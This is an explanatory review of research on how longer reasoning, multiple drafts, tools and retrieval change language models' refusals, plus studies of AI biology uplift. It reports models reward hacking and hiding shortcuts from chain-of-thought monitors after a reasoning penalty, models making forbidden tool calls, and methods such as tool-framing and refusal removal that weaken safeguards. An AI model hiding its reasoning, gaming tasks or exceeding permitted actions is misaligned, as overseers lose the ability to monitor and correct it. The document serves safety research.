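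This may also explain why Wu and colleagues found so little benefit for harmful requests. A model can recognise an openly harmful request at once, and one that answers anyway probably needs different training more than extra time. If an attacker has removed every trace of a harmful purpose, as in some of OpenAI's tests, no amount of reasoning will recover it. Reasoning is most useful between these extremes, when the text contains evidence of harm that takes work to find.

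The share of safe responses somewhat overstates safety, because Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it received the judge's highest score for harm, so responses that gave partial help counted as safe. The effort figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether a model that reasons for longer refuses more harmless ones. Fu and colleagues did measure refusals of harmless requests for a small reasoning model and two versions of it that other researchers had given extra safety training. The original refused 1.6%, and the retrained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

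### More drafts and who chooses among them

Extra drafts follow the same arithmetic as extra tokens. Imagine that someone asks the furniture shop's chatbot for another customer's address, and each draft has a 2% chance of giving it away. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten contains the address is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

With 100 drafts it is 87%. Whether this makes the chatbot more dangerous depends on what happens to the drafts.

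| Who chooses from the ten drafts | Chance that the chosen draft gives away the address |
|---|---|
| A scorer that always recognises the problem | Almost zero |
| Nobody (the software picks one at random) | 2% |
| The person who wants the address | 18% |

The shop's scorer can discard the harmful draft and send one of the other nine. It would fail only if all ten drafts contained the address, which has about a one in 100 million billion chance of happening. A user who sees all ten drafts can keep the harmful one. Most users see one answer at a time, but anyone can send the same request ten times unless the provider notices the repetition and stops them. Antonelli and colleagues' worst-of-ten rates for test-time training therefore measure what a user could get by repeating a request, rather than what a typical user would see.

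A developer's own scorer can also make answers less safe, even when nobody intends harm. If it rates only helpfulness, it may give a higher score to a draft that includes the address than to a refusal. The shop would then send the address 18% of the time instead of 2%.

The calculation also depends on the drafts being independent. At the other extreme, the chatbot might give away the address in every draft for 2% of requests, perhaps because of their wording, and never do so for the rest. Each draft would still have a 2% chance of being harmful on average, but a user would gain nothing by sending the same request again. A perfect scorer wouldn't help either, because whenever one draft was harmful, all ten would be. Real drafts probably fall in between, because the same model writes them for the same request. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, found that choosing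 among a model's drafts produces unsafe answers more often when an attacker makes the drafts more alike.

If the scorer is unreliable, extra drafts can make a harmful answer more likely. Say it ranks most harmful drafts last but mistakenly ranks one in 20 of them above every harmless draft. Each draft then has a 0.1% chance of being both harmful and ranked at the top. If the shop always sends the draft with the highest score, it gives away the address about 1% of the time with ten drafts, compared with 2% with no selection. With 100 drafts, it does so 9.5% of the time. Beyond about 20 drafts, sending the first draft would be safer.

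The shop could avoid this by using the scorer only to reject drafts and picking at random from those that remain. If the scorer missed one harmful draft in 20 and never rejected a good one, the chance of sending the address would be about 0.1% however many drafts the model wrote. The replies would be somewhat lower in quality, since the shop would no longer choose the best draft.

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the security of methods that use several drafts remained largely unexplored.

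### A misapplied penalty on written reasoning

Longer reasoning also gives developers a chain of thought that a second model can check for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models often stated that they planned to cheat on a task, with phrases such as "Let's hack". It also warned that if developers strongly penalise such statements, a model can learn to leave them out and keep cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore urges the developers of leading models to consider how their decisions affect what overseers can learn from the reasoning.

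Google later saw the problem in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

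During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might therefore have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The penalised run was small and did not contribute to any released model. At the end of it, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so an overseer would have missed many more than before, but not all of them. Google cites this episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

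OpenAI made a similar mistake while training models that it released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its software accidentally graded the models' chains of thought during parts of training. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well overseers could monitor the models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern its author would otherwise have had about the incident. The two cases suggest that penalizing reasoning can make it less informative, but that such mistakes do not always have a noticeable effect.

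Reasoning may become less informative even if developers avoid such mistakes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could make monitoring harder. One is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, which leaves overseers less to read. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains. Better pre-training and some changes in model design improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve the second. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

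The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reported a similar trend in December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. The change is uneven from one model to the next. Cheng pointed out in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, had more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

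## How search and other tools change what a model refuses

A tool brings in text from outside the model, whereas longer reasoning adds only text that the model writes. A tool can also let the model act before anyone has read its answer.

Suppose the furniture shop connects its chatbot to a web search, and a customer asks whether the maker of a bunk bed has recalled it. The software has already put a description of the search tool into the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to predict the next token. The model first writes a search query in a fixed format that the software recognises. The software runs the search and adds the page it finds to the context. The model then answers using everything in the context, including the shop's instructions, the question, its own query and the page. Fetching material in this way is called retrieval, and a model that can use tools over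 several steps is called an agent.

The model can turn down a harmful request before the search or after it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, write the chance of a harmful answer as the sum of two routes:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm, given a call) + P(no call) × P(harm, given no call)

They gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant web page. Llama-3.1-8B fetched the page for 70.3% of the requests and answered harmfully in 60.1% of those cases. It never answered harmfully without fetching the page, so it answered 42% of all requests harmfully. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of requests, but it answered harmfully from memory in 64.5% of the other cases, for a total of 67%. Counting only the harmful answers that followed a tool call would make Mistral-7B look much safer than Llama-3.1-8B.

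### Why refusals learned in conversation may not carry over

Developers mostly train models to refuse in conversation, and Qi and colleagues showed that much of this training affects only the first few words of a reply. Tool calls begin with different tokens, so training a model to open with "I cannot" may have little effect on them.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks under conditions that moved gradually from conversation to tool use, to find where refusals weaken. Instructions that encouraged tool use made little difference when there were no tools. Showing the models the relevant tools lowered refusals in all eight, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in words. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the tasks in conversation, 55% when it could see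 the tools and 10% when told to use them. Gemma-4-12B, the most resistant model, refused 94%, 87% and 78% under the same three conditions.

The first drop is less certain than the second because only the first compares results scored by different methods. An AI judge scored the conversations, while the researchers scored the other conditions by checking for harmful tool calls.

The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but the tools changed how harmful a request had to appear before the model refused it. Steering seems to lower a request's harmfulness score, while tools seem to leave the score unchanged and raise the cut-off for refusal, perhaps from 5 to 7. Rodríguez and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so models that reason before acting may do better.

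*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (ICML 2026) compares 1,040 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair have the same aim, but one states it directly and the other presents it as a series of tool operations. The tool version lowered refusal rates from 85.2% to 45.0% for gpt-oss-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models were much more likely to comply with requests for fraud or discrimination than for hate speech. Fraud can be split into steps that each look like office work, whereas the harm in hate speech is in the words, so some of the drop may come from the disguise rather than the tools. Rodríguez and colleagues, using different tasks and wording, found a drop about half as large for gpt-oss-20b.

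A model's refusal in chat also does not reliably predict what it will do with the same request when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models tools and repeated the harmful requests that each had refused in chat. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the lowest rate. It rarely called tools, but every call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe.

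Sometimes a model takes a forbidden action and refuses the request in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models in simulated workplaces such as a drug company and a school. Even with instructions that stressed safety, models made a forbidden tool call and then declined in their final message in 219 of several thousand cases. Such a refusal may still keep patient records from the user if the tool only looks them up, but it comes too late to stop a payment that the tool has already sent.

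### Retrieval without an attacker

Retrieval can make a model's answers less safe even when the retrieved pages contain neither planted instructions nor the harmful answer. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The paragraphs contained no harmful answer in 94.7% of cases, and the rate in those cases was still 7.9%. Some answers used harmless facts from the paragraphs for a harmful purpose. Others included details that weren't in the paragraphs, although the model was instructed to use nothing else.

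Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, going from 0.3% to 0.7% when the paragraphs were safe. Gemma 7B also looked resistant, mostly because it was bad at using documents. It declined 22% of harmless questions it should have been able to answer from Wikipedia.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (May 2025) reported similar results in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* for agents that did their own searching. They tested four small open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web, and did not tamper with any pages. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and either 55% or 82% with the web, depending on the software that ran the search. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without retrieval and 85% to 89% with it.

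Yu and colleagues' finding that retrieval lowered refusals to the level of "uncensored" models, whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, is true of some models but can mislead. The ordinary Gemma with Wikipedia refused 79% of requests, close to the uncensored Gemma, which still refused 75%. The uncensored Qwen refused only 6%, far less than any model with retrieval.

They then ran two controls on a Llama model with three billion weights. When they varied the amount of material, a single document lowered refusals noticeably, and four rounds of searching with ten documents each lowered them only slightly further. When they improved the search queries, the share of needed documents found rose from 17% to 50%, and the model became no less safe. Retrieval also left its answers to 250 harmless prompts about as safe as before. An and colleagues, by contrast, found that each added document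 made unsafe answers more likely, so the effect of quantity probably differs between models and set-ups.

Retrieval also improved the same small Llama model's answers to factual questions, which is what developers use it for. With access to Wikipedia, the model's score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale.

### The same page, delivered in different ways

These studies changed several things at once, because an agent that searches for itself also chooses the query and the page. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, May 2026) separates these factors by giving the model a fixed link. The researchers collected 1,405 real web pages and matched up to five of them to each of 320 harmful behaviours. They tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

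| How the model received the page | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| The researchers pasted the text into the harmful request | 2.47 |
| The model fetched the page in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| The model fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterwards | 2.44 |

If answers scoring 3 or more count as harmful, the rate of harmful answers was 28.7% with no page and 47.1% when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request. The rate without the page is high partly because a quarter of the behaviours involve reproducing copyrighted text, which these models already do often.

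Pasting in the page accounted for most of the increase, raising the score by 0.67. Having the model fetch the page added another 0.19, a difference that was statistically reliable in five of the eight models.

When the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request, its average score fell back to about the level for pasted text. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to "commitment bias", in which a model that has already acted on a request becomes less likely to refuse it. This fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that models tend to continue from the text just before. A second turn might also lower the score simply by giving the model another chance to refuse. To test this, the researchers had the model answer a greeting before it received the harmful request and the link together. The score then fell only about a third as much.

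Separating the steps lowered the score in seven of the eight models. Among six closed models, it cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 4.3% but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 23.1% to 32.7%. A developer would therefore have to test the separation on each model.

The fixed link keeps the comparison controlled but doesn't test whether models choose to search. When Nawal and colleagues supplied no link, ten of 11 models still chose to search on at least 5% of the harmful behaviours, and six did so on more than a quarter.

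### Why a page of warnings can weaken a refusal

The researchers also rated each page by how much it supported the harmful behaviour, from 1 for a page that opposes it to 5 for a page that helps with it. The average harm score was 2.91 when models fetched the pages that helped most with the behaviour, and 2.25 when they fetched pages that opposed it, such as safety warnings and fact-checks. Both scores were above the 1.80 average with no page.

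Nawal and colleagues describe this as a 25% increase in harmful compliance. The 25% is the rise in the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, so it does not mean that models fulfilled 25% more requests. Percentages also mean little on a scale that starts at 1, since the same rise is 56% when measured from 1. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, and Gemma-3-12B's score fell slightly.

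In one example, a model refused to write a bomb threat but complied after reading a fire-safety page about how to respond to such threats. The page explained evacuation and reporting and contained no threat to copy. Nawal and colleagues think that such a page makes the model draw on related knowledge from its training, whether the page supports or opposes the harmful act. In cases where a warning page raised the harm score for two Qwen models, they found that nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear in the page.

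They also measured how likely each model was to open its reply with a refusal:

| Page in the context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Warning page | 18% | 30% |
| Same warning page with its topic words replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page of similar length | 77% | 79% |

In the third row, the rewritten page still warned the reader against something but no longer identified the subject, and most of the refusals returned. For each model, the researchers chose 50 requests for which the warning page had already made the answers more harmful, so the drop in harmfulness would be smaller for typical requests.

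Relevance makes retrieval both useful and risky. With unrelated pages, the average harm score was 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. A search tool that returned only unrelated pages would be safe, but it wouldn't help a customer who asks about a bunk bed and needs a page about it.

The warning pages had little effect on most of the closed models. With copyright requests excluded, the pages raised the score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. The effect in commercial models is therefore often too small for ordinary users to notice.

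### Whether longer context is enough to explain it

Context length alone is a poor explanation for the drop in refusals. Any retrieved page makes the context longer, and models are worse at noticing harm in long texts, but the unrelated page in the Qwen experiment was about as long as the warning page and left most refusals in place.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested the same idea with five other open-weight models and documents from Wikipedia. Each harmful question came with no documents, random safe documents, on-topic documents without the answer, or documents containing the answer. Every model was safest with random documents and least safe when the answer was present. On-topic documents without the answer had mixed effects. Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe than with no documents, Phi-4-14B became slightly less safe, and Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned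 to about their starting level or below it.

That last result qualifies the explanation from Nawal and colleagues, because if a relevant topic were enough to weaken refusals, all five models should have become less safe. Half of the eight models in the May study are Qwen models, which showed some of its largest effects, so its averages may overstate the effect on a typical model. The random documents may also make models look safer than they are, because a model that tries to answer a question from a page about birds will fail without refusing.

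In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models that read images harmful questions about pictures, with and without tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text and running code. On average, the models failed to refuse about 32% of harmful requests without tools and 38% with them, a rise of 5.7 percentage points. The rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo. For the five commercial models, the increase was about four points whether the prompt was short or elaborate, so the instructions do not explain it. A version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in image tools failed to refuse 48.2% of the requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version.

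Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The rate of refusal failures was almost the same with both versions (34.2% and 34.0%), so the tool didn't have to reveal anything new. This still fits with relevance being important, because a second copy of the picture is on topic.

They favour the explanation that models lose track of the original request among the tool results. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures to refuse became more common as the model made more tool calls. But a model that is going to comply has more reason to keep using tools, so complying could be what causes the extra calls. Their other test is more convincing. When they repeated the original question and picture just before the final answer, refusal failures fell by 7.6% on average.

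### How much the effect varies

The effect ranges from almost nothing, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet read safe Wikipedia paragraphs, to an 84-point drop in refusals for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest changes came from tests that told the model to carry out a harmful task with tools. Retrieving a page or zooming in on a picture usually had a smaller effect. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Rodríguez and colleagues found that moving from conversation to tool use reduced refusals less in Llama's 70-billion-weight model than in its smaller version, but more in Qwen's 32-billion-weight model than in its smaller version.

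The user's language also affects how often models search in response to harmful requests. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, translated harmful requests from English into six languages and gave them to ten models. The models called the search tool for 46.9% of the requests in English and an average of 67.4% in the other languages. In four closed models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, a Nigerian language, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both. These models were therefore worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo, rather than more likely to search in general.

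Translating only the web page had no consistent effect. Telling the four closed models to answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly in Chinese and Hindi.

Small models can seem safer in a language they don't know well. When four of them had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, an automated check classed only 18% of their harmless answers as real refusals. In 79%, the model gave up because of the language or wrote something unusable. If a developer improved such a model's Swahili without giving it more safety training, the model might start to give harmful answers it couldn't write before.

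### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is a warning in the model's instructions. Gupta and colleagues found that this warning reduced the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. In their October study of the decision to search, Nawal and colleagues found that warnings cut tool calls for harmful requests by an average of 14.2 points. Even with warnings in both the instructions and the tool's description, the models still called the tool for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

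Safety training without tools also carries over to tool use to some extent. The same October study trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. In three cases the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still used the tool for harmless requests, though some harmful calls remained. Steering models towards refusal was less selective. Gupta and colleagues could almost eliminate unsafe calls this way, but only at strengths that also stopped harmless tool use or spoiled the output.

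In May, Nawal and colleagues tested several filters built on Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Checking pages before the model read them achieved little, because the filter flagged only 39% of even the most helpful pages. Checking the finished answers worked much better. With that check, 5.1% of requests with tool use still got harmful answers, compared with 3.6% with no retrieval, but the filter also wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of acceptable answers.

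A third filter checked the request and the page together. It flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones, the best balance of the three. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the same page, it flagged only 35%. They consider this a weakness, although many people who ask for a summary have innocent reasons. It also complicates combining this filter with separated steps, because the instruction would be harmless when the page was fetched. The developer would have to run the filter again when the next request arrived.

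Separating the steps is more attractive because it did not reduce the models' accuracy on trivia questions. Shortening the page was less effective. The harm score was still 0.58 higher than with no retrieval when the models received summaries instead of full pages, and 0.88 higher when they received only the most relevant passages. Those passages are still relevant to the request, and relevance seems to cause the problem.

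When a tool can take actions, a developer can also enforce rules outside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira used software to check each tool call and block forbidden ones. The models attempted forbidden calls just as often, but leaks of private information fell in all six. However, someone must specify the forbidden calls in advance, and a harmful plan made up of permitted calls would get through.

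Tools could also be built to make a model safer, for example by looking up the developer's policy or checking a medical claim before the model answers. Yu and colleagues measured an improvement in factual answers, which is some evidence for fact-checking, since wrong advice can also hurt people. The case for policy lookup is less clear. The experiments with warning pages suggest that showing a model cautious text does not make it cautious, and a policy on bomb threats would also show it text about bomb threats. But warning pages are written for the public, while a policy would give the model instructions, and safety instructions had partial success in these experiments. A developer could test policy lookup by comparing refusals with and without it, using harmless requests on the same topics to check for over-refusal.

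## Whether fewer refusals mean more harm in the world

When a search tool or a steering vector makes a model refuse less often, researchers usually record the damage as a higher harmful compliance rate. That rate counts how often the model is willing to answer. Before an answer can do harm, it usually has to be correct, the person who asked has to be able to use it, and they have to go on and do something harmful with it:

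P(harm) = P(answer) × P(correct, given an answer) × P(the person can use it, given that it is correct) × P(they do harm, given that they can use it)

Refusals change only the first factor. How much the others matter depends on the harm. The debt collector's threatening letter can frighten its reader even if it gets the law wrong, so the compliance rate is a fairly good guide to harm for such letters. It is a worse guide for complicated crimes, because instructions that don't work are of little help to someone planning one.

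### Two models that the rate puts in the wrong order

Suppose a burglar asks two hypothetical models how to get past a particular alarm. One answers but can't give instructions that work, while the other can but usually refuses.

| | Willing model | Capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 90% | 10% |
| Answers that are correct | 5% | 80% |
| Requests that get a correct answer | 4.5% | 8% |
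| Requests that get a correct answer once refusals are gone | 5% | 80% |

The burglar gets a correct answer nearly twice as often from the capable model, even though the willing model's harmful compliance rate is nine times as high. The capable model's answers are also more useful because four in five are correct, whereas the willing model gives 19 wrong answers for every right one. A burglar who needs to ask probably can't tell which one is right.

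The models' order would change if the burglar wanted an abusive letter, because the letter wouldn't need to be correct. It would also change if the alarm's manual were online, because then neither model would help much. So we can't tell from the rate alone which model is more dangerous.

### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, studies the difference between the last two rows of the table. It defines a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in those capabilities between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. In the burglar example, the gap is half a percentage point for the willing model and 72 points for the capable one.

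The direct way to measure the gap would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They used an estimate instead:

effective dangerous capability ≈ harmful compliance rate × accuracy on related harmless questions

An automated judge measured compliance on 1,111 harmful questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The researchers measured accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that test related knowledge but are mostly harmless. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so they could score even questions the model would have refused.

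They tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, before and after removing the safeguards by known methods. On the biology questions, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The gap therefore grew with model size in both families.

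Before their refusals were removed, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A developer who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest was about as safe as the smallest. For open-weight models, that comparison omits the most important measurement, the score after removal, because users can remove the refusals themselves.

If compliance starts near zero and ends near its maximum at every size, the gap is roughly the model's accuracy. Larger models are usually more accurate, which makes the growth of the gap less surprising. The more informative result is that refusals could also be removed from the larger models while leaving their knowledge intact.

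The estimate may understate the growth, because a model that guessed at random among four options would be right 25% of the time. Suppose removal raised compliance to 95% at every size. The smallest Llama model would then score 0.52 and the largest 0.81, while random guessing would score 0.24. After subtracting 0.24 from both models' scores, the largest model's score is about twice the smallest's.

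Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two families of models, that none of the models had special protection against tampering, and that their measure is a proxy. A model that is worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones would score too high. One of the two removal methods also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models.

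### What an automated judge can recognise

The AI judges that produce compliance figures like these can recognise a refusal more easily than they can check whether an answer would work. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the project, describes a case in which software reworded a harmful question into a nearly harmless one about a character in a story. The judge still gave the answer a high harm score, because it has limited ability to tell whether an answer serves the original aim.

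Antonelli and colleagues' check for meaningless text would not solve this problem, since a wrong answer can be fluent. Checking facts would require an expert in each subject, which is expensive for thousands of answers and risky when the subject is weapons.

Judges can also make a model look safer than it is. Fu and colleagues' scoring, for example, counted partial help as safe. Even a model's willingness to help can be hard to judge, and Xiong and colleagues' two judges disagreed widely about the same model. A change of a few points in a harmful compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that the danger has changed, especially if one judge did all the scoring.

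### Help with written problems

Researchers have to give models to people to learn whether the answers are useful. Zhang, Knight and colleagues did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities. "In silico" means that all the work took place on computers.

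Participants worked either with several leading models from mid-2025 or with ordinary internet searches and no AI. The second condition shows what people could already do without a model. Ten participants from fields such as English and film answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task in one condition. The tasks came from eight tests, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

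People with models did better on seven of the eight tests. Their overall accuracy was just over 17%, about three and a half times the roughly 5% for people with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and a September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison suggests that models can make up for a lot of missing training, but the experts might have done better with as much time.

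The exception was a long virology task, on which the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues think this left less for the models to add, because participants had to interpret the right material rather than find it. If so, the models helped on other tasks partly by making published information faster to find.

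### What the 90% figure means

The study's most quoted result, on safeguards, is that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Scale AI describes this as "nearly 90% indicating no meaningful barriers".

The 89.6% are the participants whose general comments after each task showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, according to an AI model that searched the comments. Nobody asked them directly about safeguards, so they may have met no refusals, got past them easily or not thought them worth mentioning. The same analysis found references to model refusals in the comments of 22% of people working without a model, so its labels on this subject do not seem reliable.

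When the researchers ran four models by themselves on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the questions. But participants could choose from several models, so if one refused, they might just have switched to another. For someone with that choice, whether at least one capable model will answer matters more than the average compliance rate.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better than refusals, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They did not compare the two in their study. A model that gave such answers would have a higher harmful compliance rate, since a judge would see it answering willingly, but it might still do less harm. It would also mislead honest students who asked similar questions.

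A study without laboratory work can show that models help untrained people solve written problems they could not otherwise solve, but not whether those people could obtain materials, carry out the physical work or notice when something had gone wrong. The researchers also chose the problems and knew the answers, whereas someone planning harm would have to work out which problems needed solving.

### Help in a laboratory

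In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous content.

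Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So even with the filters off, the models did not noticeably increase the number who finished. But the trial had no group with the filters on, so it can't show how much the filters would have reduced the models' help.

The trial also can't rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

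The two studies tested models from the same generation, so the models' age does not explain why they helped so much more on written tasks than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching.

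Bad advice was probably another reason. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went back to the trial's transcripts and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examines one task that begins with planning on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen suitable materials, of whom 12 succeeded, or 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part to as much as 41%. The researchers say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that led to the unworkable plans, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit.

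Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, go further and warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience as protection. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* is more neutral, stating that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

No experiment can ethically test whether useful help leads to actual harm, so the best available evidence is opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They therefore expected harm to rise much less than usefulness, though a doubled risk would still be very serious.

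### When a model becomes more capable after release

Longer reasoning and tools improve a model's work whatever the user's aim. A code runner that finds a mistake in a furniture shop's stock list will find the same kind of mistake in a fraudster's list of victims. So a safeguard can become inadequate even if the model's weights don't change.

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests of some kind at release, and 30% of its answers are correct. Users then get correct answers to 3% of these requests, which the developer decides is acceptable. A year later, better software lets the model search and check its work, and 60% of its answers are correct. Users now get correct answers to 6% of requests, although the model refuses as often as before. If the tools also double the share of requests it answers, as they did for some models in the experiments on tool use, that rises to 12%.

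Longer reasoning can also make some models refuse more harmful requests, because it helps them recognise those requests. If someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse, that benefit disappears and extra reasoning only improves its answers.

Several measurements suggest that better software or more skilled users could get better results from the same models. In the novice study, people with models scored 25.3% on a test of molecular biology methods, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%, so participants could have nearly doubled their score by copying its answers. On most tests, people with models scored higher the longer they spent on a task, while the scores of people without models hardly changed.

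Scores can also change when only the set-up around a model is different. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests how well models apply rules with nested exceptions, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 89.7% to 98.5% on one set of cases. It attributes such shifts to the model version, the surrounding software and the prompt format, but does not isolate the effect of each.

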